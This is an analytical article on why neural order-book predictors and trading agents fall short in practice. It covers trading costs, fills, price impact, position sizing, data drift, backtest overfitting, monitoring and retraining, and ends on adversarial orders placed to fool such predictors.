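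More information can lead such an agent to take more risk. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent $5,000 to trade about 100 Nasdaq stocks in a backtest covering one October. The agent returned 7.8% without news and 11.6% with genuine news. But with news, the volatility of its returns rose from 14% to 30%, its largest drawdown rose from 2.3% to 4.7%, and the most it held in a single stock rose from 39% of its money to 80%. One month is too short to tell whether the extra return was skill. The backtest also left out fees and slippage, the difference between the price an agent expects and the price it gets. Such omissions are common. Xia and colleagues found explicit transaction costs in only 47 of 80 studies of trading agents.

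### Break-even accuracy

Costs decide how accurate a predictor has to be. Let p be the share of trades on which the predicted direction is right, m the size of the price movement, and c the cost of a round trip, meaning a purchase and the later sale. A right call gains m, a wrong one loses m, and both cost c, so the expected profit per trade is

p × m − (1 − p) × m − c = (2p − 1) × m − c

This is zero when

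p = (1 + c/m) / 2

Traders measure such small amounts in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. If m is 5 basis points and c is 2, the agent needs to be right 70% of the time to break even. At 60%, it would lose one basis point per trade on average. Prices typically move less over shorter horizons, so the agent must be right more often, as the table shows for a cost of 2 basis points.

| Price movement (basis points) | Break-even accuracy |
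|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 2.5 | 90% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 55% |

Trading on price movements smaller than 2 basis points would lose money even with perfect predictions. Costs also differ between markets. *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question* (Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.5 basis points as the lowest fee for trading immediately on Binance's main Bitcoin futures market. Two such trades cost 3 basis points before the spread, which raises the break-even accuracy for a 5-basis-point movement from 70% to 80%.

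The formula assumes that the price always moves. In the first section's invented confusion matrix, it rose after 110 of the 190 "up" predictions and fell after only 20. If rises and falls are 5 basis points and the round trip costs 2, the average profit is

(110 − 20) / 190 × 5 − 2 = 0.4 basis points

So an agent can make a little money even though only 58% of its "up" predictions were right, but it would lose money at a cost of 2.5 basis points.

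Gains and losses are seldom equal either. If a right call gains g and a wrong one loses l, the break-even accuracy becomes (l + c) / (g + l). With a gain of 4, a loss of 6 and a cost of 2, that is 80%. Losses can easily be larger than gains if the predictor anticipates small movements well but misses large ones. A rule that sells early when a trade goes wrong reduces l, but it also turns some trades that would have recovered into losses, so p falls as well.

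Published accuracies are not always directly comparable with these thresholds. *Price predictability in limit order book with deep learning model* (Lee, 2024) reports that a network trained on recorded Apple data from 2022 was right 54% of the time over all three classes. Its directional accuracy of 71% is above the 70% threshold, but that figure counts only cases where the network had correctly predicted that the price would move, and an agent can't identify those cases in advance.

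Lee also found that some accuracy has no trading value. When the label compared the average of the next 20 prices with the average of the last 20, DeepLOB was 65.9% accurate. A naive method that carried forward the latest known value of this measure was 64.8% accurate. Much of the "trend" had already happened by the time of the prediction, and a trader cannot buy at past prices.

### Orders that do not fill

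An agent can try to avoid paying the spread by posting a limit order to buy at the bid and waiting for a seller. Many exchanges also charge a lower fee for such orders, or even pay the agent a small amount. But the agent tends to buy when its prediction of a rise is wrong. If the price is about to fall, sellers fill every order waiting at the bid, including the agent's, but if it is about to rise, they may never reach the agent's order and the agent misses the gain.

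Suppose a predictor forecasts 100 price rises and is right about 60 of them, and the agent posts a buy order at the bid each time. All 40 orders based on wrong forecasts fill, because the price falls through them. If half of the orders based on right forecasts fill before the price rises, the agent makes 70 trades and is right on 30 of them, which is 43%, compared with 60% for the forecasts.

Albers and colleagues provide some of the best evidence of this effect because they measured it with real orders. For a week in February 2024, they kept a minimum-sized buy order at the best bid and a sell order at the best ask on Binance, regardless of any prediction, and cancelled an order only when the price moved away from it. Of 232,897 orders, 127,051 (55%) filled. The chance of a fill was as low as 30% when the queue on the order's own side was long and the opposite queue was short, which usually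 precedes a price move in the order's favour. It exceeded 90% when the queue lengths were reversed. On average, the price moved against orders after they filled.

*Market Simulation under Adverse Selection* (2024) reports that, for various assets, most waiting orders that fill show a loss immediately afterwards. In *Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026), a simulated agent had to sell a fixed quantity of Bitcoin on recorded data. Waiting orders improved the average result when they filled, but the agent had to finish with an expensive market order when they didn't.

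This matters for neural predictors because of what they learn. In Lee's experiments, a network given only the best prices predicted the direction correctly 50% of the time. Adding the imbalance between the two queues raised this to 70.5%, almost the accuracy achieved with all the data at the best prices. So the network mostly detects when everyone can see that one queue is about to run out, which is when a waiting order on the favourable side is least likely to fill. Albers and colleagues had more success with a model designed to detect when the imbalance was misleading. At those moments, the agent can join the short queue, have its order filled quickly and still benefit from the price move.

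### Delay and the agent's own effect on the price

Delay reduces m. If half of a 5-basis-point movement happens before the agent's order arrives, 2.5 basis points remain and the break-even accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. A faster but cruder predictor may therefore be worth more than a slow and accurate one. But the faster part of a hybrid system does not always handle the most valuable traffic. In the system of Hong and colleagues, the switch handled 45% of the traffic but only 38% of the potential transaction value.

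Large orders have a cost that no predictor can remove. Institutions usually split them into many small ones, and the whole sequence, called a metaorder, still pushes the price. Across many markets, the push roughly follows a square-root law:

I = σ × Y × √(Q / V)

Here I is the price change, σ the share's daily volatility, Q the size of the metaorder, V the day's trading volume, and Y a constant, often around 0.5. If a share has a daily volatility of 2% and the agent buys 1% of the day's volume, it moves the price by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 10 basis points. The price rises gradually as the agent buys, so the average share costs about 7 basis points extra, which would wipe out an expected gain of 5 basis points. The same signal can therefore be profitable for an agent trading a few hundred shares but not for one trading a hundred thousand.

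Researchers often choose their data to keep this problem small. Zhang and colleagues picked liquid shares for DeepLOB so that slippage and impact would stay low. Nagy and colleagues, whose agent orders one share at a time, used a simulator that gives the agent a worse price once it has used up the shares at the best price. But the simulator leaves out how other traders notice and respond, which is the larger part of the problem.

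Newer simulators use neural networks to generate the other traders' orders, so the simulated market can respond. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five such simulators respond realistically. It inserted metaorders of 100 small orders into simulated trading in five Nasdaq shares. It then ran each simulation again with the inserted orders hidden from the model, to separate the model's reaction from the mechanical effect of removing shares from the book.

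All five models produced a price impact, although their developers had only trained them to predict the next message. But the exponent relating impact to order size ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, compared with 0.5 in a square-root law. An order four times as large moves the price about twice as far in real markets, but would move it between 2.4 and 5.4 times as far in these simulators. Real prices also lose a third to a half of the increase after the buying stops, while the simulated prices lost none of it. A policy trained in such a market would probably avoid large orders too strictly and never learn that waiting lets the price recover. Nigmatulin and colleagues warn that an agent can learn a policy that is optimal in the simulator but wrong in the real market.

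### From good forecasts to complete trades

Briola and colleagues tested more directly whether a good classifier produces usable signals. They trained DeepLOB on recorded data for 15 Nasdaq shares from 2017 to 2019 and predicted price changes 10, 50 and 100 order-book updates ahead. They refused to run a backtest, on the ground that it would have to assume that every order fills, costs nothing and leaves the price alone. Instead they counted complete transactions, each consisting of an opening and a closing trade. They compared the transactions that the predictions would have triggered with those that perfect foresight would have triggered, and calculated

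share correct = transactions in both lists / transactions in either list

A predicted transaction counts as correct if the agent enters at some point during the right movement and does not leave too early. Results on this measure can differ greatly from the usual scores. In one constructed example, a series of predictions has an F1-score of 0.64 but produces no correct transactions. In another, the F1-score is only 0.29, but all three transactions are correct because the errors occur where they do no harm.

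On the real data, DeepLOB did best on shares such as Bank of America and Pfizer, whose spread is nearly always the minimum of one cent. For predictions fifty updates ahead, its F1-scores on these shares ranged from 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 on shares with wide spreads. Yet even for the shares with narrow spreads, only 11% to 17% of transactions were correct. Results for two of the shares show that filtering out uncertain predictions made performance worse.

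| Minimum probability | Pfizer: F1 | Pfizer: correct transactions | Bank of America: F1 | Bank of America: correct transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 15% | 0.61 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 14% | 0.62 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 8% | 0.71 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0% | 0.76 | 2% |

A strict filter keeps the predictions that are most often right, so the F1-score rises. But a trade needs two usable signals in the right order, and the filter often removes the one that would have closed the position. The agent is then left holding shares after the price has turned. (A developer could add a separate exit rule, which this measure does not consider.)

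One weakness of the measure is that it ignores how much each transaction earns. Briola and colleagues' figures on spreads suggest that it therefore overrates the most predictable shares. In 2019, Bank of America's average spread was 1.05 cents, and the smallest rise that counted as "up" was one cent. An agent that correctly predicted a one-cent rise, bought at the ask and sold at the bid would have lost 0.05 cents a share. To earn anything, it would have needed a larger rise or had to use waiting orders, which have the problems described above.

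### How position size magnifies overconfidence

An agent with a real advantage can still ruin its owner by trading too much. The standard way to see this is a series of even-money bets, in which the agent stakes a fraction f of its account each time and either wins or loses that amount. If it wins with probability p, the expected growth in the logarithm of the account is

p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

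This is largest when f = 2p − 1, known as the Kelly stake after John Kelly, who published the idea in 1956. The stake is 20% of the account at p = 0.60 and 10% at p = 0.55.

Now suppose the agent estimates its probability of winning at 0.60, but the true probability is 0.55. It stakes 20% of the account, and its expected log growth is almost exactly zero. With a stake of 10%, the account would have grown about 0.5% per bet. The table shows how an account of €100 changes over 100 bets, of which the agent wins 55, as it would on average.

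| Agent's estimate of p | Stake | Growth per bet | Account after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 5% | 0.4% | €146 |
| 0.55 (correct) | 10% | 0.5% | €165 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.0% | €99 |
| 0.65 | 30% | −1.6% | €20 |
| 0.70 | 40% | −4.5% | €1 |

The agent makes the same predictions in every row and gets the same number right, and only its confidence differs. An estimate that is too low by 0.025 reduces growth by a quarter, and one that is too high by 0.05 eliminates it.

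A share does not double or lose all its value within a second, so a trading agent's "stake" is the amount it would lose on a wrong prediction. Risking 20% of an account on a movement of 5 basis points would require a position 400 times the size of the account, which no broker should allow. The proportions still hold for smaller stakes. In a real market, larger positions also move the price more, so an overconfident agent takes too much risk and also pays higher trading costs.

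Some designs build this problem in. *Automatic Financial Trading Agent for Low-risk Portfolio Management using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Bu and Cho, 2019) describes a cryptocurrency agent that scores each possible action, applies the softmax function to the scores, and trades the fraction this gives for the chosen action. If "buy" scores 1 and two other actions score 0, the agent spends 58% of its cash. If training had produced scores twice as large, it would spend 79%, with the same ranking of actions and no better evidence. The scores estimate future reward, and the resulting fraction need not match the probability of being right.

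Staking less than the formula recommends protects the agent if its estimate is too high, and gives up little growth if the estimate is correct. If the agent's estimate of 0.60 is correct, half the Kelly stake still gives about three quarters of the maximum growth, 1.5% per bet instead of 2.0%. If the true probability is 0.55, half the stake happens to be the amount that maximizes growth.

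## Why accuracy falls on new data and in changing markets

An agent's confidence comes from past data, and the betting example above showed that an estimate five points too high can cancel all of the agent's growth. Published scores for trend predictors are often too high by more than that. Some of this error arises when a market changes after training, but some is there from the start because the test was too easy or the researcher picked the best of many attempts.

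### Fifteen networks on unfamiliar shares

Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison in *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction*, using LOBCAST, a software framework they built to test 15 neural networks under equal conditions. They first repeated the published experiments on the Finnish dataset FI-2010, testing on the last three of its ten days. They then built two datasets in the same format from recorded Nasdaq trading in Netflix, Cisco, SoFi, Wingstop, Shoals and Landstar, one covering ten trading days in July 2021 and the other ten in February 2022. For each new dataset, they trained every network from scratch on six days, tuned it on two and tested it on the last two.

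The F1-scores below are averages over five horizons, from 10 to 100 order-book events, and over five training runs with different random starting weights. The "published" column covers only the horizons that each original paper reported.

| Network | Published | FI-2010, re-run | Nasdaq 2021 | Nasdaq 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiNCTABL | 0.801 | 0.826 | 0.612 | 0.592 |
| DLA | 0.787 | 0.734 | 0.577 | 0.566 |
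| Axial-LOB | 0.820 | 0.734 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| DeepLOB | 0.789 | 0.714 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| CTABL | 0.743 | 0.696 | 0.597 | 0.581 |
| DeepLOB with attention | 0.788 | 0.673 | 0.601 | 0.589 |
| LSTM | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.569 | 0.561 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.470 | 0.632 | 0.570 | 0.568 |
| TransLOB | 0.873 | 0.594 | 0.577 | 0.504 |
| CNN1 | 0.579 | 0.581 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| DAIN | 0.668 | 0.556 | 0.559 | 0.541 |
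| CNN2 | 0.450 | 0.505 | 0.555 | 0.558 |
| TLONBoF | 0.530 | 0.497 | 0.573 | 0.542 |
| MLP | 0.518 | 0.480 | 0.555 | 0.531 |
| ATNBoF | 0.671 | 0.409 | 0.531 | 0.480 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.618 | 0.576 | 0.558 |

Part of the loss appeared even on the original data. When Prata and colleagues retested the networks on the same Finnish shares, the average score fell from 0.675 to 0.618, and the score of TransLOB, an early transformer, fell from 0.873 to 0.594. Eight of the 15 networks had no public code, and several papers left out training settings, so the team had to search for settings. Because their search was limited, the retest may have underrated some designs.

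The best networks lost the most on the Nasdaq data. BiNCTABL, the tiny network from the speed comparison above, dropped by 21 points in 2021, and at the longest horizon it fell from 0.92 to 0.59. Five networks scored higher on the 2021 shares than on the Finnish ones, although the paper's abstract reports a significant drop for all models. Every network ended up between 0.53 and 0.61. Combining them did not help, as a further network trained on the outputs of all 15 scored 0.559.

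Prata and colleagues offer two explanations: Nasdaq is a more efficient market, and the best designs overfitted FI-2010. The table supports the second explanation, because a market that is harder to predict should have hurt the weak networks too. Years of adjusting designs to the same three test days would produce this pattern.

The labels complicate the comparison, though, because Prata and colleagues used one threshold for all six Nasdaq shares. At one horizon, 65% of Cisco's training examples counted as "stable", compared with 5% of Netflix's. Part of a network's score could therefore come from identifying the share, which doesn't help a trader. This may be why even the weakest designs did fairly well.

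They also ran a backtest on test days in mid-July 2021. A simulated trader with $10,000 bought one share at each "up" prediction and sold at a "down" if it held any. It paid neither fees nor the spread, and adding the spread would have worsened every result. Even without these costs, the strategy made money only on Netflix and Landstar. Most networks lost money on SoFi and Shoals, the shares with the worst daily returns. Returns followed the shares' own rises and falls, as expected for a trader who never sells short, so the test provides little evidence about the predictions.

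LOBCAST trained each network on data from the same weeks as its test, so it does not show how a predictor's accuracy falls in use. A network trained in 2021 and still running in 2022 without retraining might have done worse than the last column suggests.

### Whether markets have become harder to predict

Berti and Kasneci argue that prices have become less predictable over the years. When predicting 50 steps ahead on Intel shares, their network TLOB had an F1-score of 0.669 on 21 June 2012 and 0.602 on 30 January 2015. They attribute this to traders finding patterns and trading on them until they disappear, and cite older research in which known patterns in British and American share returns faded.

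The mechanism is plausible, but two days are very weak evidence for it. Berti and Kasneci reply that one day of Intel data contains hundreds of thousands of orders, and that the 2012 day was the only one freely available. The second point answers the charge of cherry-picking, but the orders within a day are still not independent, because they share the same news and volatility. TLOB scored 0.621 at this horizon on 29 and 30 January 2015 combined, so if it scored 0.602 on the 30th, it must have scored roughly 0.64 on the 29th. If scores can differ by about four points between neighbouring days, the gap of under seven points between 2012 and 2015 could easily be chance.

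Lee tested DeepLOB on Apple shares on every trading day of 2022, which gives a better sense of ordinary variation. Daily accuracy averaged 54.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so two days picked at random would typically differ by about five points.

Scores do not fall steadily on more recent data. TLOB scored 0.75 on Bitcoin in January 2023 at the shortest horizon, compared with 0.61 on Tesla in 2015. On data from autumn 2024, Schaurecker and colleagues' best scores ten steps ahead were 0.735 for Bank of America and 0.667 for Apple. The gap between these two shares over the same months is as large as the gap between Intel's two years. Sampling and labels vary between these experiments, so the results don't prove that predictability has held up, but they suggest that the choice of asset matters at least as much as the year.

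A proper measurement would separate the effect of a model's age from the difficulty of the test period. *Drift Happens* (2026) does this with a forgetting curve. The curve comes from training a model on data up to each of many dates, testing each version on many later periods, and averaging the accuracy of all tests with the same time gap between the end of training and the test period. The experiment used yearbook photographs, and none of the order-book studies above reports such a curve.

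### Where newer models hold up better

Newer designs have outperformed older ones on recorded data from after 2010, but by uneven margins. TLOB's average lead over the best older network was 7.7 points on Intel but only 1.3 on Tesla and 1.1 on Bitcoin. The small message-based networks of Schaurecker and colleagues had a modest lead on test days that came after all the training days, as in live use. But there were only fourteen such test days for Bank of America, three for electricity and one for Apple.

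Good results on FI-2010 remain a poor guide to these gains. MLPLOB, the simple network in the TLOB paper, beat BiNCTABL at every horizon on FI-2010 but lost to it at the two longer horizons on both Tesla and Bitcoin. Researchers still compete on the dataset. In 2026 Hedges reported a faster network that beat the best published scores at two of four horizons, by 0.5 and 0.25 points, on the same three days of Finnish trading in June 2010. Researchers have made so many attempts on this test set that such small leads are almost no evidence of how a network would perform in any other market.

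Evidence on moving a model to another market is mixed, and most of it concerns models that generate orders, not trend predictors. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues trained TradeFM on 2024 data for American shares, then tested it on the more volatile first nine months of 2025 and on Chinese and Japanese shares that were not in its training data. They report that it performed well in both tests, which they attribute to using inputs that do not depend on a share's price level or trading volume. *Painting the market* (2025) found weak transfer even between two Nasdaq shares. On most measures, its model trained on Google reproduced Intel's order book less accurately than one trained on Intel, although the Intel model also did this poorly.

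A predictor that stays accurate in a new market may still be useless if the trading rules there differ. Zhong and colleagues note that on mainland Chinese exchanges, traders cannot sell shares on the day they buy them, daily price moves are limited, and private investors dominate. An agent that opens and closes positions within seconds could not use its usual decision rule there.

One recent result suggests that models often get the size of their forecasts wrong on new data. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (2026) tested models on daily American share data, refitting each one every month from 2021 to 2024. XGBoost, a program built from decision trees, beat the neural networks with every combination of training period and input length. In nine comparisons, the researchers then multiplied the forecasts by a single number fitted on the preceding twelve months, and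 gaps between models of 0.20 to 1.03 shrank to less than 0.00015. This correction pushed nearly all the forecasts towards zero, which means the networks had been predicting movements that were far too large. Once corrected, no model predicted the next day's return much better than another. An agent that sized its positions by the raw forecasts would have taken large risks for almost no expected gain.

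### Changed inputs and changed meaning

A predictor learns a relation between inputs, such as the quantities waiting in the order book, and outcomes, such as a rise in the price. Its accuracy can fall because the inputs change while the relation stays the same, or because the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. In symbols, the joint probability of an input x and an outcome y is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

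P(x) is how often each situation x occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each outcome y is to follow it. Statisticians call a change in P(x) covariate shift and a change in P(y | x) concept drift, though many authors use "drift" for both.

Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time in calm trading and 50% of the time in volatile trading, and the market is calm 80% of the time.

| | Share of calm moments | Accuracy when calm | Accuracy when volatile | Overall accuracy |
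|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Inputs change | 40% | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Relation changes | 80% | 60% | 50% | 58% |

Overall accuracy is the same in the last two rows, but the remedies differ. If the market has only become more volatile, the predictor is as accurate as before in calm moments, and the agent can avoid trading in volatile ones. If the relation has changed, perhaps because faster rivals now act on the same imbalance between buyers and sellers, the predictor is less accurate even in calm moments, and the old training data reflect a relation that no longer holds.

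The two changes also differ in how a firm can detect them. A firm can detect a rise in volatility at once by monitoring the inputs, without waiting for any outcome. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) describes a program that searches the inputs for points where their distribution changes and retrains the model for the affected intervals. The researchers tested it on electricity records and on artificial financial data with abrupt changes in interest rates, not on real markets. This kind of monitor would miss the change in the last row of the table, because the order book looks the same as before. It may also flag harmless changes, such as a higher share price that the normalisation already handles.

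Changes also differ in speed. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on supply chains, repeats a common division into sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. A new minimum price step would change a market overnight, whereas rivals adopting a similar predictor would change it over months. Recurring drift is a particular problem for models trained only on recent data. For example, trading is hectic in the minutes after the market opens each morning, so a model trained only on the last few quiet hours will lack patterns it needs the next day.

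### How a backtest misleads

A backtest can show profits that the strategy will not earn on new data, even if the market does not change. The most common reason is selection. When a developer tries many variants of a strategy on the same data and keeps the best one, its result reflects luck as well as skill. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) notes that a computer can easily search through millions or billions of variants.

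Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Over a year, a ratio of 1 is respectable and 2 is very good. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed correcting this number for the trials behind it. The correction starts from the highest ratio that luck alone should produce among N independent strategies without any skill. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), an online explanation of the method, gives it as

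best by luck = s × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratios among the trials, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For strategies without skill, s is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years in the backtest, which gives these annual Sharpe ratios:

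| Variants tried | 1 year of data | 4 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

A developer who tests ten worthless strategies on a year of data should expect the best one to look respectable, and with a hundred it should look excellent. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a fairly small number of trials is enough to produce a strong result by chance. It also criticizes analysts for rarely disclosing how many trials they ran, a number needed to correct the results for repeated testing.

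The length of the data matters more than the number of trials. In an example from *Backtesting and Validation*, a researcher tries 36 versions of a rule on twenty years of monthly returns and reports the best, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.8. By the formula, luck would produce about 0.5 over so long a period, so selection alone is a poor explanation for 1.8. In a one-year backtest it would produce 2.1. Over three days, a typical test for an order-book network, the best of 15 worthless strategies would show an annualised ratio of about 16. (Real variants share many of their trades, which makes the effective number of trials smaller, but no plausible reduction rescues a three-day test.)

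A backtest also misleads when information from the future reaches the model, which can happen through normalisation and thresholds, as described earlier, or through the way the data is split. Neighbouring inputs to DeepLOB share 99 of their 100 snapshots, so assigning examples to training and testing at random puts near-copies of test examples into the training set. Splitting by date removes most of the problem, but the last training labels can still depend on prices from the first minutes of the test period. Schaurecker and colleagues prevented this by building their labels so that none crossed the boundary. Testing only on companies that are still listed today also leaks future information, because it leaves out those that went bankrupt. This is called survivorship bias. Xia and colleagues found that only 50 of 80 studies of trading agents split their data in time order, and 48 controlled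 for survivorship.

Splitting the data by date does not prevent the leak mentioned earlier for news-based predictors, in which a language model's training text already contains the outcome. Removing company names and dates from the prompt helps only if the model can't recognise the events from the remaining details. Testing on a period after the model's training ended avoids the leak, but for a recent model that period may be only a few weeks, and the table above shows that a short test can establish little.

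Unrealistic simulated trades can produce very large returns. *Temporal Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (T-KAN) for High-Frequency Limit Order Book Forecasting*, a student paper by Makinde (2026), reports a 132% return on FI-2010, a ten-day dataset, from a network with an F1-score of just 0.40. DeepLOB lost 83% in the same simulation. The simulated agent traded at the mid-price and paid one basis point in costs, so it never paid the spread. FI-2010 also contains only normalised values, and Prata and colleagues note that the original order book cannot be reconstructed from them. Makinde's DeepLOB scored 0.34, while theirs scored 0.78. He attributes his low scores partly to splitting the data by day, but Prata and colleagues also split it by day.

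### What happened to strategies after their backtests

Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading. A fall of that size would reduce a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 to about 0.4.

*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading algorithms with their later results. LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* gives the backtest period as 2010 to 2015 and the later period as June 2015 to February 2016. Any single measure of backtest performance explained only 1% to 2% of the differences in later results, and annual returns in the two periods were negatively correlated.

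The banks' strategies are stronger evidence than the 888 algorithms, which had only eight or nine months of results. Over so short a period, luck alone gives annual Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of about 1.2, which would have hidden real differences between the algorithms. Neither study can show how much of the fall in performance came from selection and how much from a change in the market, and neither deals specifically with neural networks. But a network has many more settings to tune than a typical bank strategy, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

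### How soon a firm can notice a decline

Because a trading firm learns the outcome of every prediction, it can watch for a fall in accuracy directly. How long this takes follows from a standard calculation. Suppose accuracy has been 60% and the firm wants to detect a fall to 55%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if accuracy has fallen. The number of independent predictions it needs is

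n = [(1.645 × √(0.60 × 0.40) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.60 − 0.55)]² ≈ 600

The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number needed.

| Accuracy falls from 60% to | Predictions needed | At one a day | At one every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 7 months | 25 minutes |
| 55% | 600 | 2.4 years | 1 hour 40 minutes |
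| 58% | 3,700 | 15 years | 10 hours of trading |

An agent that trades on daily forecasts can thus lose its advantage long before the loss is statistically detectable. If prices move by 20 basis points and a round trip costs 2 basis points, the agent earns an average of 2 basis points per trade at 60% accuracy and nothing at 55%. It could trade for more than two years without profit before this test was likely to detect the drop in accuracy. Forecasting a hundred shares each day shortens the wait, but by much less than a hundredfold, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

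The table's figures are too optimistic for short horizons because the predictions are not independent. If a network predicts the price ten seconds ahead, ten times a second, it makes 6,000 predictions in ten minutes. These cover only 60 separate ten-second intervals, and a single jump in the price determines the outcome of a hundred predictions. Counting all 6,000 as independent evidence would make chance fluctuations in accuracy look like certain declines.

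Leaving out overlapping predictions does not fully solve the problem, because accuracy also varies from day to day. Lee's test for Apple used about 31,500 predictions a day. If they had been independent, daily accuracy would have had a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, but the actual figure was 3.7. At that level of variation, detecting a lasting fall of five points takes about four days. For Microsoft, where a simpler version of the network had a daily standard deviation of 11.4 points, it takes about six weeks. A firm can detect a fall sooner by comparing each day only with past days of similar volatility, if it has enough of them.

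Frequent checking also produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on fresh data every day for twenty trading days, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed. A continuous monitor therefore needs a stricter limit, which delays detection of real changes.

DriftGuard describes two standard tools for detecting such changes. DDM tracks a classifier's error rate and signals when it rises significantly above a baseline. ADWIN keeps a window of recent observations and looks for a statistically significant difference between its older and newer parts. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) evaluates another detector, FEDD, on forecasts of computer load at a large financial institution. FEDD needs time to restart after each alarm, so it handles short, sudden changes badly, and a trading agent can lose the most during such changes in a market.

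### What retraining can break

The obvious response to a decline in accuracy is to retrain the network on recent data, and there is good evidence from outside trading that this helps. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows that a language model trained on old news had 30% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on later text than one with recent updates. In trading, Lee retrained DeepLOB for each test day on the preceding 20 days, and its accuracy stayed fairly constant throughout 2022. But Lee did not also test a version that was not retrained, so it is unclear how much of that stability came from retraining.

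A short, recent training period reflects current market conditions but contains few examples of rare events. If a network is trained on only the last 20 days, its data may not include a crash, and its predictions can have the same confidence during a crash as on any other day. A longer period includes past crashes but also relationships that no longer hold. No rule determines the right length, and a developer who tries several and keeps the one with the best backtest is again selecting among trials.

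Training can also fail. In LOBCAST, about half the runs in the search for good settings ended with an F1-score no better than 0.33. Five of the designs varied by more than five points between runs that differed only in random starting weights and data order. A firm that retrains every night without supervision will eventually produce a bad network by chance. If an automatic process deploys it immediately, the agent trades on its predictions the next morning.

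Every retrained network is also a new component, and evidence about the old one does not apply to it. The new version may have the same overall accuracy but make different mistakes, for instance confusing falls with rises where the old one confused falls with stability. A minimum probability chosen for the old network may then let through too many or too few trades, and engineers would need to rederive any controller based on the old error rates. If a firm retrains nightly, it may never gather enough predictions from one version to test it properly. By the calculation above, detecting a five-point fall in accuracy for Apple takes four days, and the firm would have replaced the network four times by then.

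Recent data also include the agent's own effect on the market. If the agent's buying regularly pushes the price up for a few seconds after an "up" prediction, the next version learns to predict those rises. Its measured accuracy improves because it is partly predicting the effect of its own trades, but its profits do not improve, because the price falls back when it sells. If many firms retrain on the same turbulent week, their agents may also come to hold similar positions, which adds to the losses when they all sell.

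Retraining less often avoids some of this. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, retraining only after a drift alarm caused no significant loss of accuracy for most of the computer-load series, although the researchers recommend a fixed schedule for some series. Whether this holds for prices is an open question, because markets, unlike computer load, include opponents who profit when a forecast is wrong.

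A safer routine is to run the new network beside the old one for some days, giving it live data but letting it send no orders. Because both networks face the same market conditions, the variation between days largely cancels out of the comparison, and a difference shows up sooner than if they were tested in different weeks. The firm switches only if the new version is clearly better, and keeps the old one ready in case it needs to switch back. Since the new version sends no orders during the test, the firm can't see how the market will respond to them, so the first trades after a switch should be small.

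## How others can mislead the predictor

A trader who would profit from an agent's mistakes has a reason to cause them. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model make a mistake. The best-known examples are photographs altered too faintly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network name the wrong object.

Markets are unusual in that outsiders supply part of the predictor's input. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, point out that someone who wants to fool an image classifier often has to alter a physical object, such as a stop sign, and hope that the change still works in the camera's image. A trader only has to place an order, because the exchange adds it to the order book and sends the book to everyone, including the agent.

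Placing an order puts an attacker's money at risk, though, because someone may trade against the order before the attacker cancels it. The order also leaves a record. The attacker has to place it without knowing what other traders will do in the next few seconds, and normally doesn't know which network the agent uses.

### Small orders, large errors

Goldblum and colleagues tested how much protection these constraints give. For each of three shares, Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, they trained a linear classifier, a network of ordinary layers and an LSTM on recorded Nasdaq order books from September and October 2019. Each model received one minute of data, reduced to the quantity-weighted average of the prices in the book, and predicted whether this average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

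In the first experiment, the attacker knew the model's weights, the correct answer and the whole minute of trading in advance. A program searched for orders worth up to $100,000 in total that would make the model's prediction wrong. For comparison, the researchers inserted random orders worth more than $2 million. The table shows the model's accuracy for Ford. Random guessing would give 33%.

| Model | Original data | Random orders | Chosen orders |
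|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary layers | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% |
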